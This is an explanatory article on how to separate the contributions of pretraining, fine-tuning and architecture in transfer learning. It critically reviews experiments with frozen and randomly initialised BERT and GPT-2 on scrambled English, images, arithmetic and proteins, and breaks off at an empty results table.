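# Separating what pretraining and fine-tuning contribute to transfer: frozen weights and random initialisation

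## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one body of data and then using it on a different task, usually after some further training. Most language systems work this way. Transfer can also succeed where there was little reason to expect it. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, a language model trained on web text, and trained it further to sort small photographs into ten classes. The network received each picture as a sequence of 1,024 grey values, one per pixel. It labelled 67.8% of the test pictures correctly, compared with about 10% expected from guessing.

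That task contains no English, and three things could explain the score. The architecture might suit long sequences of any kind, whatever its weights. The weights GPT-2 learned from text might be useful for pixels. Or the network might have learned all it needed from the labelled pictures, so that the earlier training hardly mattered. One accuracy score is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) faced the same difficulty in *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, with a model that did well on English sentences after they had swapped every word for another. Experiments to separate the three explanations change one ingredient at a time and measure the score again.

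### Networks and their two rounds of training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The calculation runs in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The architecture specifies the number of layers, their widths and what each computes, but not the values of the weights. Training feeds the network examples, measures its error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each shift is called a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its size.

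The weights need starting values before the first training step. Random initialisation, the usual choice, sets them to small random numbers, which for GPT-2 come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training from scratch means starting from these random values and training all the weights on the task itself.

Most of the networks in this research are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (such as pieces of words, patches of an image or single pixels), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of similar blocks. Inside a block, a self-attention layer lets each token's list take in information from other tokens, and a feedforward layer then transforms each list separately. The stack is called the body, and the head is the small output layer that turns the body's results into an answer for one task. A few minor parts also matter: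 the input layer, the positional embeddings, which mark each token's position, and the layer norm parameters, which rescale the numbers inside each block.

Two transformers, BERT and GPT-2, come up often. Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced BERT in *BERT* (2018). They trained it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, mainly to guess hidden words from the context on both sides. Its smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million weights. OpenAI trained GPT-2, announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model has 1.5 billion weights, but the experiments on pictures and arithmetic mostly use a 12-layer version with about 120 million.

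That first, large training run is pretraining, and it takes place before anyone knows or uses the task of interest. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on that task. Devlin and colleagues load the pretrained weights, attach a new head and then train head and body together on labelled examples. For a task with two possible labels, the new head on the smaller BERT has 1,536 weights, about one for every 70,000 in the pretrained model. No fine-tuning run in their paper took more than an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rented AI hardware. Fine-tuning can change all 110 million weights, however, so the head's small size is weak evidence that fine-tuning contributed little.

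Researchers freeze a weight by holding it at its starting value while they train others. To make a linear probe, they freeze the whole body and train only a linear classifier on its outputs. For each label, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the outputs, and it picks the label with the largest sum. A probe that can tell nouns from verbs shows that the body's outputs carry that distinction in a form a weighted sum can pick up. This result needs checking because, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes, a probe can score well by memorising individual words. Researchers therefore also run control tasks, in which each word type gets a random label.

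### The four conditions

Two choices define most of these experiments. The body starts from pretrained or from random weights, and the researchers then freeze it or train it. Rothermel and colleagues ran all four combinations, with these results on the pixel task:

| Starting weights of the body | Body frozen | Body trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | random-frozen: 44.2% | random-tuned (training from scratch): 62.0% |
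| Pretrained | pretrained-frozen: 54.7% | pretrained-tuned (ordinary fine-tuning): 67.8% |

The two scores in each column differ only in the starting weights, so subtracting the random score from the pretrained one gives the pretraining gain. Here the gain is 10.5 points with the body frozen and 5.8 points with the body trained. Because the gain depends on whether the body is trained, which statisticians call an interaction, the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning do not simply add up.

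The random network in that subtraction is the architecture-matched baseline, and leaving it out can mislead readers badly. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) compares pretrained networks for reading EEG, the electrical activity of the brain. On one dataset of imagined movements, the network REVE beat another, EEG-DINO, by 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each network gained about 0.05 from its pretraining, and the gap between them was already there with random weights. A reader who saw only the two pretrained scores would wrongly credit the gap to REVE's pretraining.

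Maye-Lasserre and colleagues draw most of their evidence from the frozen column because, once labelled examples start to change the body, its outputs mix what pretraining produced with what the task training added, and nobody can assign a gain to the original pretrained weights. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) makes the same comparison with a much larger model, testing six frozen layers of the language model Gemma 4 31B against six frozen random layers of the same width. On one of its three tasks, the training loss of the random version stayed at the level of guessing throughout 50,000 steps.

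Comparisons in the trained column test whether pretrained weights are a better place to start, which is a more practical question. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) makes this comparison with EfficientNet-B5, an image network, using the same data splits, optimiser and evaluation. The network reached 88.0% accuracy from random weights and 91.4% from pretrained ones. The random version had a longer training schedule, so the gap is hard to attribute to too little training. Wu and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with BERT models of several depths.

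Their other experiment, which freezes BERT and trains only a head, belongs to the bottom row. It compares pretrained-frozen with pretrained-tuned, so it measures what training the body adds when the weights are already pretrained. A large drop after freezing can't show that pretraining contributed little, though it is sometimes read that way, because the comparison doesn't include a random network.

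Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, did include random-frozen controls, but their best-known comparison runs along the diagonal: a frozen pretrained GPT-2 against transformers trained from scratch. That changes the starting weights and the amount of training together. A tie between the two would be interesting for anyone who wants to save computing time, but it would not say what either ingredient is worth. (In the table above there is no tie. The network trained from scratch is ahead by 7.3 points.)

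Other experiments fall between the rows. In partial reinitialisation, researchers replace some pretrained layers with random weights and then fine-tune the whole network to find out which layers matter. Statistics-only initialisation uses random weights with the same mean and spread in each layer as the pretrained weights. It tests whether pretraining helps merely by setting the weights to a convenient scale. Researchers can also keep the architecture and repeat the pretraining on different data.

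### What "frozen" leaves free

Almost no study freezes everything, because a new task needs a new head, which has to be trained. Studies that describe a model as "frozen" differ in what else they train. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues train a linear layer and one small component that pools the body's outputs into a single list. Lu and colleagues freeze the self-attention and feedforward layers but train the head, a new input layer, the positional embeddings and the layer norm parameters. Rothermel and colleagues do the same, so the frozen scores in the table are not linear-probe scores.

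These extras make up only about 0.086% of the network, but training them can greatly improve its accuracy. When Lu and colleagues trained only the head of their frozen GPT-2, it classified 25% of colour CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Training the layer norm parameters as well raised this to 54%, and also training the input layer and positional embeddings raised it to 68%. The body's main weights were the same throughout. A frozen score therefore reflects both the pretrained weights and the parts the researchers left trainable, so two frozen scores are comparable only if both studies left the same parts trainable.

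### What "contribution" can mean

Papers on transfer use "the contribution of pretraining" to refer to at least four different quantities, which need not agree.

The most common measure is the final score, which the pretraining gain is based on. Pretraining can also change how fast a network learns. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, the network compares two strings of five bits and reports where they differ. A frozen pretrained GPT-2 and a frozen random one both end at 100%, so the gain in score is zero, but the pretrained network gets there in roughly a fortieth of the gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained network finishes 6.5 points higher but takes about as many steps as the random one. Speed is also hard to define. Rothermel and colleagues object to counting steps until a network stops improving when some networks stop at much lower scores. Instead, they count the steps each network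 needs to match the pretrained-frozen score. The random-frozen network never reaches that score on any of their four tasks, so its speed can't be measured this way.

Pretraining can also reduce the amount of labelled data a task needs. If a pretrained network needs 1,000 labelled examples to reach the score that a randomly initialised one reaches with 10,000, pretraining has replaced 9,000 examples, even if the two networks score the same once labels are plentiful. Researchers have to shrink the task data deliberately to see this benefit. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) does so because a network with less task data must depend more on its pretraining. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues repeat their main analyses with 32 and with 128 labelled recordings per class.

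The last sense is feature reuse, which means that the fine-tuned model still uses patterns it learned to detect in pretraining. No single score in the grid can establish this. Pretrained weights might raise accuracy because they contain a useful detector or because they are easy to train from, and the gain would look the same either way.

### Why a probe of the frozen model is not enough

Feature reuse is the sense that matters most to interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Probing a pretrained model for grammar takes little compute, but finding grammar there doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model relies on it, because the probe uses a frozen model, which belongs in a different column of the grid from the fine-tuned one.

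There is good evidence that the inference fails. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes recovered linguistic properties that the models did not need for the task, and much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) rather than from training on the task. In synthetic tests, probes found a property well above chance even when the researchers had added it to the data as random noise. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, note that probes can read rich linguistic features out of pretrained models, yet the same models often rely on crude shortcuts after fine-tuning. They hypothesise that whether a model uses a feature depends both on how easily the feature can be read out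 after pretraining and on how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data provides. If they are right, probing before fine-tuning cannot settle which features the finished model will use.

A probe can also err in the other direction. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) found that probes on the first six layers of BERT scored near chance on every task they tried. When task data was plentiful, partial reinitialisation gave quite different results about which layers mattered. The two methods agreed much more closely when there was very little task data, perhaps because a short fine-tuning run leaves the network close to the frozen model that the probe examines.

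Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2020) remove a property from the network's internal representation and measure how much performance on the main task drops. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a similar test to a probe that uses the internal activity of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to separate true statements from false ones. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's output depended on changed the model's answer up to 27% of the time. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for features picked at random.

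## BERT on scrambled English: both ablations in one study

Pretraining teaches a language model a lot about individual words, and most English tasks let the model use that knowledge. Wu and colleagues wanted to know how much pretraining still helps when word knowledge is useless. They replaced each word in a dataset with a different word, using the same replacement every time, then fine-tuned BERT on the scrambled text and tested it on text scrambled the same way. BERT still did well on several tasks. To find out why, they ran two ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. One ablation removed the pretraining, while the other kept it but froze BERT's body during fine-tuning.

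### How the scrambling works

In one film review, "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". Every other "worst" in the training and test reviews also became "engaging", but the labels stayed the same, so whatever BERT had learned about "engaging" in pretraining was now misleading.

Wu and colleagues chose the replacements in two ways. Similar-frequency scrambling, which produced the sentence above, pairs words that are about equally common in the dataset and that BERT's tokenizer splits into the same number of pieces. A word's embedding often reflects its frequency, and this method roughly preserves that information. Random scrambling ignores frequency and turned the same phrase into "kitsch theatrically tranquil andys loaf shorty lauper". They also tried pairing the most common words with the rarest, and the results were close to those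 of random scrambling.

Swapping words consistently preserves much of the text's structure, even though the result looks like nonsense. Sentences keep their length and word order, and words that used to occur together still do, under new names. With enough labelled reviews, a network could learn that "engaging" is now a sign of a negative review, much as it would learn a foreign word. In tasks that compare two sentences, words shared before scrambling are still shared afterwards, so a network that checks for overlap can use it without having learned what any word means.

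### Scores on six tasks

Four of the tasks require one label per example. In SST-3, the model classifies film reviews as positive, negative or neutral. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing. The other two are sequence labelling tasks, which require a label for every word. In EN-EWT the label is the word's part of speech, and in CoNLL-2003 it marks whether the word belongs to a name.

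Wu and colleagues compared BERT with three simpler systems. The first was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Theirs started from GloVe vectors, which represent each word as 300 numbers already learned from web text. The second was a bag-of-words model, which for the classification tasks gives each word a weight for each label and ignores word order. The third, shown in the "guessing" column below, picks labels at random in proportion to how often they occur in the training data. All scores run from 0 to 1. Most are accuracies, but SST-3 and CoNLL-2003 use F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses.

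| Task | BERT, English | BERT, scrambled (similar frequency) | BERT, scrambled (random) | LSTM, English | LSTM, scrambled (similar frequency) | Bag of words, English | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-3 | .71 | .65 | .64 | .62 | .57 | .59 | .33 |
| SNLI | .91 | .84 | .82 | .78 | .72 | .66 | .33 |
| QNLI | .91 | .82 | .79 | .68 | .62 | .62 | .50 |
| MRPC | .86 | .82 | .78 | .72 | .69 | .70 | .50 |
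| EN-EWT | .97 | .86 | .81 | .85 | .80 | .65 | .09 |
| CoNLL-2003 | .95 | .74 | .72 | .75 | .61 | .28 | .02 |

On all four classification tasks, BERT with scrambled words beat the LSTM with real ones. The margin was widest on QNLI, at .82 against .68, even though scrambling lowered BERT's score more there than on the other classification tasks. Scrambling lowered BERT's scores further on sequence labelling, by 11 points on EN-EWT and 21 on CoNLL-2003. Wu and colleagues concluded that BERT's pretraining transfers to scrambled text in classification but not in sequence labelling.

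These scores alone only weakly support that conclusion, because guessing scores 50% on QNLI and almost nothing on CoNLL-2003. After scrambling, BERT kept 78% of its advantage over guessing on QNLI and 77% on CoNLL-2003. SNLI and EN-EWT are also nearly equal, at about 88% each. Evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task has to come from networks without pretraining.

MRPC scores need a different correction because most of its pairs are paraphrases. *GLUE* (2018), which introduced the benchmark collection that includes MRPC, gives the share as 68%, so a program that always answers "yes" would score about .68. The scrambled LSTM's .69 therefore shows almost no learning, while BERT's .82 is still well above .68.

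### Frequency and leftover meaning

Preserving word frequency accounts for only a small part of BERT's scores on scrambled English. When words were swapped at random instead of for words of similar frequency, scores fell by another 1 to 4 points on classification and 2 to 5 on sequence labelling. The drop should have been much larger if BERT had done well mainly because the swaps kept common words common.

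The swaps might also have preserved meaning by accident. If "good" often became "great", a model could keep using what it had already learned. Wu and colleagues checked this by testing the bag-of-words model on scrambled sentences without retraining it. This model relies entirely on which words predict which labels, so its scores would have stayed high if many swaps had preserved meaning. They fell sharply under both kinds of scrambling, which is good evidence against many such swaps, at least for single words.

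The check doesn't cover overlap between sentences. The bag-of-words model receives the two sentences of a pair as separate lists and adds up weights for each, so it can't detect that a word occurs in both, in scrambled or normal text. BERT's self-attention layers can compare words directly. Overlap could therefore explain some of BERT's lead on SNLI, QNLI and MRPC, though not on SST-3, which has no pairs. Of the four tasks, SST-3 is also the one where BERT's lead over the scrambled LSTM is narrowest.

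### Taking away the pretraining

A network of BERT's size might be able to learn the scrambled vocabulary from the labelled examples alone. To test this, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERTs with random starting weights on the similar-frequency data and compared them with pretrained BERTs.

They repeated the comparison at several depths, because a bigger network can fit more whatever its starting weights. They varied the number of transformer layers in the randomly initialised networks, and made pretrained networks of the same depths by removing the top layers of the 12-layer BERT and attaching the head to the highest remaining layer. At each depth the two networks have the same architecture, so the difference between their scores is the gain from pretraining.

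On the classification tasks, pretrained networks did better than randomly initialised ones at every depth, and the gain grew with depth. On sequence labelling, a randomly initialised BERT learned to tag scrambled words about as well as a pretrained one across depths, so pretraining contributed little there.

The LSTM would have been a misleading baseline here. Pretrained BERT beat it by 13 points on both MRPC and scrambled CoNLL-2003, but on scrambled CoNLL-2003 BERT kept most of that lead without any pretraining. The lead there must therefore come mainly from the architecture, the size or the way the networks trained.

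Wu and colleagues also ran the LSTM on scrambled text with random word vectors in place of GloVe. No score changed by more than .01. SST-3 rose from .57 to .58, MRPC stayed at .69 and CoNLL-2003 fell from .61 to .60. They suspect that the LSTM relearns everything from the task data, and that larger networks may be able to rely more on pretraining.

A simpler explanation is that GloVe supplies only word vectors, and scrambling attaches each vector to the wrong word, so hardly anything pretrained is left to help. BERT's pretraining also shaped the layers above the word vectors, and scrambling doesn't change their weights. Because the two models differ in which parts were pretrained as well as in size and architecture, comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of size. The published LSTM runs also don't include one on ordinary English without GloVe, which would show whether the vectors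 help this LSTM at all.

The size comparison in the paper also looks wrong. Wu and colleagues put their LSTMs at around 1 million weights and a one-layer BERT at around 3.2 million. But *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019), a study of small BERT models, gives 39.2 million for a two-layer BERT. The full 12-layer model has 110 million, so each layer has about 7 million and a one-layer BERT would have about 32 million. The 3.2 million is probably a misplaced decimal point, and the real size ratio is about ten times what the paper suggests.

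### How fair the comparison was

The pretrained and random BERTs had the same architecture but were trained differently. According to the appendix of the April 2021 version, Wu and colleagues tried seven learning rates for the pretrained models and only one, 0.0001, for the models trained from scratch. The best of seven attempts will usually beat a single attempt, even if the two kinds of network are equally good. Rothermel and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate could reverse a comparison of this kind.

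The scratch models did train for far longer, so it is less likely that they scored lower simply because they trained too briefly, a common fault in such comparisons. Longer training can't fully make up for a poor learning rate, though, since a network may never settle if its steps are too large, and may stall in a bad region if they are too small. The longer schedule also means that the study compares final scores and doesn't fairly measure how much faster a pretrained network learns.

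The pretrained models' advantage in tuning may explain some of their gain on classification, and only a search over learning rates for the scratch models would show how much. On sequence labelling, the pretrained models had the same advantage but finished barely ahead. More tuning for the scratch models could only have narrowed that gap or reversed it, so the finding that pretraining hardly matters for sequence labelling is safer than the finding that it helps classification.

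Cutting layers off BERT creates a separate problem, because the lower layers were trained to feed the layers above them, not to produce a final output. A six-layer network cut from BERT therefore differs from one pretrained with six layers from the start. *Well-Read Students Learn Better* compared the two approaches on ordinary English. Small models with their own pretraining beat models cut from the bottom of a 12-layer BERT, and the difference was greatest for the shallowest models.

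If the same holds on scrambled text, truncation understates the value of pretraining, most of all at small depths. That alone would make the gain from pretraining appear to grow with depth. The single learning rate could have the same effect if 0.0001 suits a deep stack less well than a shallow one. Wu and colleagues' finding that deeper networks gain more from pretraining may still be right, but it is the least well-supported part of the ablation. The full 12-layer comparison involves no truncation and is the best single test in the set.

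### Keeping the pretraining and freezing the body

In the other ablation, Wu and colleagues froze all of BERT's pretrained weights and trained only a classifier head, again on similar-frequency scrambled text. They attached the head to each layer in turn and compared each result with a fully fine-tuned BERT of the same depth.

Freezing lowered the scores significantly on SST-3, QNLI and MRPC. The size of the drop depended heavily on which layer the head was attached to. On SST-3, the frozen model did best with the head on layer 2. Later layers were less useful, although they took more computation to produce.

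One possible reason is that later layers mix each word with its neighbours in ways that suit real English. When the words are wrong, this mixing may blur the information the head needs about which scrambled words are present. Much less of this mixing has happened by layer 2. But Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that lower layers of BERT also work better for classifiers on normal text, so the peak may have little to do with scrambling.

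On SST-3 and QNLI, the scores of the fully fine-tuned models rose and fell with depth in roughly the same way as those of the frozen models. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the pretrained layers give fine-tuning a good place to start. MRPC was the exception, with frozen scores that levelled off while the fine-tuned scores kept rising. They suggest that this could be an artefact of MRPC's small size, only about 3,700 training examples. Dataset size can certainly matter, since *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* found through partial reinitialisation that the value of a pretrained layer changes dramatically with it.

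The similar shape of the two curves is weak evidence, because depth could affect frozen and trained networks alike for reasons unrelated to pretraining. For example, some tasks may need more steps of computation. The randomly initialised networks test the role of the starting weights much more directly.

The loss from freezing is easier to interpret. The frozen body still processes "engaging" as praise, and a small head can only partly correct for that, so fine-tuning has to change BERT's body for the model to handle scrambled words.

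### Whether the two stages interact

Wu and colleagues conclude that pretraining and fine-tuning are both important and that they interact. They write that freezing BERT leads to much less transfer, and that too much training on the task erodes the benefits of pretraining.

In the classification experiments, removing the pretraining lowered the scores, and so did freezing the body, so neither the pretrained weights nor the task training produced the full result alone.

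The study can't show whether pretraining and fine-tuning interact in the statistical sense, because it doesn't include a frozen random BERT with a trained head. Without that model, we can't measure how much pretraining helps when the body is frozen. Suppose a frozen pretrained model scores .60 on some task. Pretraining helps very little without training the body if the frozen random model scores .58, but a great deal if it scores .40. The reported results are consistent with both cases.

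The evidence is weaker for the claim about too much task training, because neither ablation varied how long the pretrained BERT trained or how many examples it saw. The closest evidence is the sequence labelling result. Every word in those datasets has its own label, so each sentence provides far more training signal than it would in a classification task, and a network that starts from random weights may be able to catch up. But the tasks also differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues suggest that sequence labelling depends more on knowing the individual word, which scrambling destroys. Repeating one task with increasing amounts of labelled data would separate these explanations.

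### The 2022 version

Wu and colleagues published a revised paper in May 2022, at a workshop on representation learning. The scores in the main table and the conclusion about pretraining and fine-tuning stayed the same. The new version refers to supplementary results on DeBERTa, a later BERT-type model, and on the whole GLUE collection. It also adds an experiment testing whether BERT had learned to undo the scrambling.

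A model could undo the word swaps by making the embedding of "engaging" more like the old embedding of "worst". For about 30% of the words in BERT's vocabulary, Wu and colleagues measured how similar each word's embedding was to that of its replacement, before and after fine-tuning. The similarities hardly changed. They then trained a probe on each layer to recover the original word from its scrambled counterpart, along with a control task, and found relatively little information about the swaps in any layer. Fine-tuned BERT apparently does the task without translating the text back into English, but the experiment doesn't show how.

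The revised paper ends with a new warning that if BERT can do well on meaningless sentences, its benchmark scores on real sentences may not be reliable evidence of understanding. The warning is reasonable, but "meaningless" goes too far, because the scores show only that BERT can manage without its prior knowledge of words. Random scrambling gives every word its own replacement, so anyone with the key could recover the original text and its meaning. BERT also trained on scrambled examples before the test, which gave it a chance to learn what the new words predict.

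### Later work with swapped words

A follow-up with the same first author casts doubt on how general the 2021 scores are. In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on English with swapped words. Its accuracy fell from .93 to .54 on QNLI, barely above guessing, and from .88 to .68 on MRPC, the same as always answering "yes". BERT had scored about .8 on both in the 2021 study. RoBERTa was trained for three to five passes through the data, using the better of two learning rates.

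RoBERTa recovered when it was further pretrained on 15 million tokens of Wikipedia with the same swaps before fine-tuning, reaching .82 on QNLI and .80 on MRPC. The pretrained layers could evidently still be useful with a new vocabulary, but the labelled examples had not been enough to connect the two. The 2021 and 2022 experiments differ in both the model and the learning rates, so it is hard to say which of these made BERT succeed where RoBERTa failed.

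Results differ even between drafts of *Oolong*. In the first draft, Wu, Papadimitriou and Tamkin (2022) reported that swapping tokens lowered the average GLUE score by 21%, about half the 40% loss from replacing all the embeddings with random numbers. In the final version, the detailed scores average about .48 for swapped tokens and .50 for random embeddings, although the text still describes swapping as much less harmful. Results from scrambled fine-tuning seem to depend heavily on the details of training, so a single score for "BERT on scrambled text" should not be read as a fixed property of the pretrained weights.

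More recent studies put the scrambled examples in a prompt, so the model has to learn the pattern without any change to its weights. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) added a control that the BERT study lacked. Besides a consistent swap, it tested an inconsistent one that gives a word a new random replacement each time it occurs. No model can learn the inconsistent swap, so the score on it shows how well a model does using the unswapped words and other clues. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence that the model learned the code.

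With 20 worked examples, the language model Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the consistent swap and 64.7% under the inconsistent one. With 50 examples, the gap widened from 7.6 points to 10.1. Most other combinations of model and task showed smaller gaps, and in two cases the inconsistent swap scored slightly higher. The 70-billion-weight version scored higher overall, but Fang and colleagues found no larger gap than in the 8-billion one. The same control would have been valuable in 2021. Most of Llama's 72.3% did not come from learning the swaps, and much of BERT's .82 on scrambled QNLI may likewise come from information that any scrambling would leave intact.

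*Rashid* (2026) swaps letters for a different purpose, to create languages that can't have appeared in a model's pretraining data. The researchers checked whether the models could decode the text first, but the models failed to undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions.

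## Frozen language models on images, arithmetic and proteins

Scrambled English keeps much of the structure of English, so a network trained on English may still be able to use that structure. Lu and colleagues froze the self-attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2 and used the network to classify bit strings, images and proteins, none of which are language. They hypothesized that self-attention, given enough training text, learns ways of relating the items in a sequence that work for any sequence.

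Freezing self-attention makes the test demanding, because no other part of the model moves information between tokens. The new input layer processes each token separately, and the new output layer uses only the last token's result. The model can therefore compare two pixels or two amino acids only through GPT-2's attention layers, which were trained on web text.

### Seven tasks without language

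Two of the tasks use bit strings. In Bit Memory, the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the full string. Bit XOR is the five-bit comparison described earlier. ListOps is arithmetic on nested lists. For example, the answer to [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0] is 4. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), each image is split into 64 square patches. The single-pixel task from the first section is a harder version of CIFAR-10. In the last task, the network sorts proteins into 1,195 fold types from their amino acid sequences.

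| Task | Pretrained-frozen | Random-frozen | Trained from scratch | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit Memory | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | GPT-2, 12 layers |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% | GPT-2, 12 layers |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 38% | 3 layers, published score |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% | GPT-2, 12 layers |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% (72.1% with 36 layers) | 61.7% | 70.3% | GPT-2, 3 layers |
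| CIFAR-10, single pixels | 38.6% | 36.1% | 42% | 3 layers, published score |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 9% | 12 narrower layers, published score |

Lu and colleagues concluded that the frozen language model performs about as well as a fully trained transformer on all seven tasks. They took this as evidence that GPT-2 had learned computations that don't depend on the type of data.

The last column of the table weakens that conclusion a good deal, because only three of the scratch scores come from a network with GPT-2's 12 layers. Lu and colleagues explain that 12-layer transformers were hard to train from scratch on these fairly small datasets, because training diverged or the network overfitted, so they used smaller networks or scores from other papers. The worst mismatch is on CIFAR-10, where their main table compares a frozen network with 36 layers and 774 million weights to a scratch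 network with three layers. At 12 layers the frozen network scores 68.2%, below the scratch network. An LSTM trained from scratch beat both, with 73.6%. On the protein task, where freezing appears to win most clearly, the 9% scratch score comes from a smaller transformer in another study, and a published LSTM score of 12% nearly matches the frozen network.

The random-frozen column is the baseline with the same architecture. Compared with it, pretraining helped on six tasks and tied on Bit XOR. The gap on Bit Memory is larger than it looks, because a network that copies the visible half of the bits and guesses the rest will score 75%. The random-frozen network, at 75.8%, had therefore learned almost nothing about retrieving the right string. The pretrained network restored the string perfectly, and its first attention layer visibly attended to the stored string that resembled the masked one.

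### Model size and the scale of the weights

Lu and colleagues also tried bigger versions of GPT-2 on CIFAR-10. With 12, 24 and 36 layers, the frozen pretrained networks scored 68.2%, 69.8% and 72.1%, and they expected larger models to do better still. But the frozen random networks improved just as much, from 61.7% to 64.0% and 65.7%. The pretraining gain was 6.5 points at the smallest size and 6.4 at the largest. Bigger frozen networks were better on this task, then, but not because they had got more out of their pretraining. (They also had more parameters to train, since a deeper and wider network has more layer norm parameters and larger input and output layers.)

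Depth mattered more on ListOps. With only the first two layers, a pretrained network scored 36% and a random one 16%, but with six layers they scored 38% and 35%. Lu and colleagues suggest that pretrained layers mix information between tokens faster, and that a random network can make up for this with enough layers.

Pretraining may help only because it leaves the weights at a convenient scale. Lu and colleagues tested this with statistics-only initialisation, which keeps only the mean and spread of each layer's pretrained weights.

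| Starting weights (all frozen) | Bit Memory | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Single pixels | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 100% | 38.4% | 98.0% | 68.2% | 38.6% | 12.7% |
| Random, pretrained statistics | 100% | 37.4% | 97.2% | 56.5% | 33.1% | 11.0% |
| Random, default statistics | 75.8% | 34.3% | 91.7% | 61.7% | 36.1% | 9.3% |

They concluded that a better scale can't replace pretraining. That is plainly right for the two CIFAR-10 tasks, where copying the statistics made the random network worse. On the other tasks, copying them recovered the entire gain on Bit Memory, about seven-eighths of it on MNIST, three-quarters on ListOps and half on proteins. Because the random network got a perfect Bit Memory score without training on text, GPT-2's perfect score doesn't show that it had learned to match similar items in text, though it had looked like the best evidence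 of this.

### How much the layer norm parameters do

The layer norm parameters, which made a large difference on CIFAR-10 in the first section, also mattered on other tasks. Before each attention and feedforward layer, layer norm standardises the 768 numbers that represent a token, then multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. GPT-2's 12 layers have about 37,000 of these scales and shifts. Training them can amplify some of the 768 channels and reduce others almost to zero, which changes what the frozen attention layers respond to.

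When Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer, the pretrained network classified 23% of MNIST digits correctly and the randomly initialised one 25%. Training the layer norm parameters as well raised these scores to 96% and 83%. On ListOps, the pretrained network went from 15% to 36% and the random one from 17% to 35%. Most of this improvement therefore did not depend on pretraining. Bit Memory was the exception, because layer norm training raised the pretrained network from 76% to 94% but left the random one at 75%.

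The pretraining gain on CIFAR-10 was the same size when the layer norm parameters were frozen as well. The pretrained network scored 61.5% and the randomly initialised one 55.0%, a gap of 6.5 points.

Lu and colleagues report two ListOps scores for a pretrained GPT-2 with only the output layer trained. One is 15%. The other is 33%, from an experiment in which they stored the body's outputs and then fitted the output layer to them as a regression. The body was the same in both cases, so the 18-point difference apparently came from how they trained the output layer. This discrepancy should have made readers cautious about every number in these experiments.

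### One learning rate for everything

Lu and colleagues trained their transformers with a learning rate of 0.001 on every task except proteins, where they found 0.0001 worked better. Using the same learning rate for every network makes the comparison unfair if different networks need different rates. A rate that works for 100,000 trainable parameters may be far too high for 120 million, because large steps can damage pretrained weights that freezing leaves unchanged.

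Their own paper contained a sign that this was happening. When they unfroze all of the pretrained GPT-2, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2% to 32.9%. They acknowledged that keeping the same learning rate was not ideal but didn't try another.

Rothermel and colleagues reran four of the seven tasks with a 12-layer GPT-2 in all four conditions, trying learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 for each. They picked the best rate using validation examples held out from training, and averaged the test scores over three random seeds. The original study's code had no validation set, and the study's reported scores appear to come from single runs. They left out the two bit tasks, which transformers already solved perfectly, and the protein task, which the published code didn't support.

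ListOps also needed repair. Its sequences run from 500 to 2,000 tokens, but the code cut them off at 512 and dropped the closing brackets. Without those brackets, many problems have no definite answer. For example, [MAX 2 [MIN 3 5] 9] is 9, but if the inner bracket closes after the 9, the answer is 3. The frozen network tied with the scratch-trained one on this task at 38%, but this is very weak evidence about how the two compare, since neither could have solved long problems from the data the code supplied. Rothermel and colleagues restored the brackets and let the network read 2,000 tokens.

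Their full results, with standard errors, were:

| Condition | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
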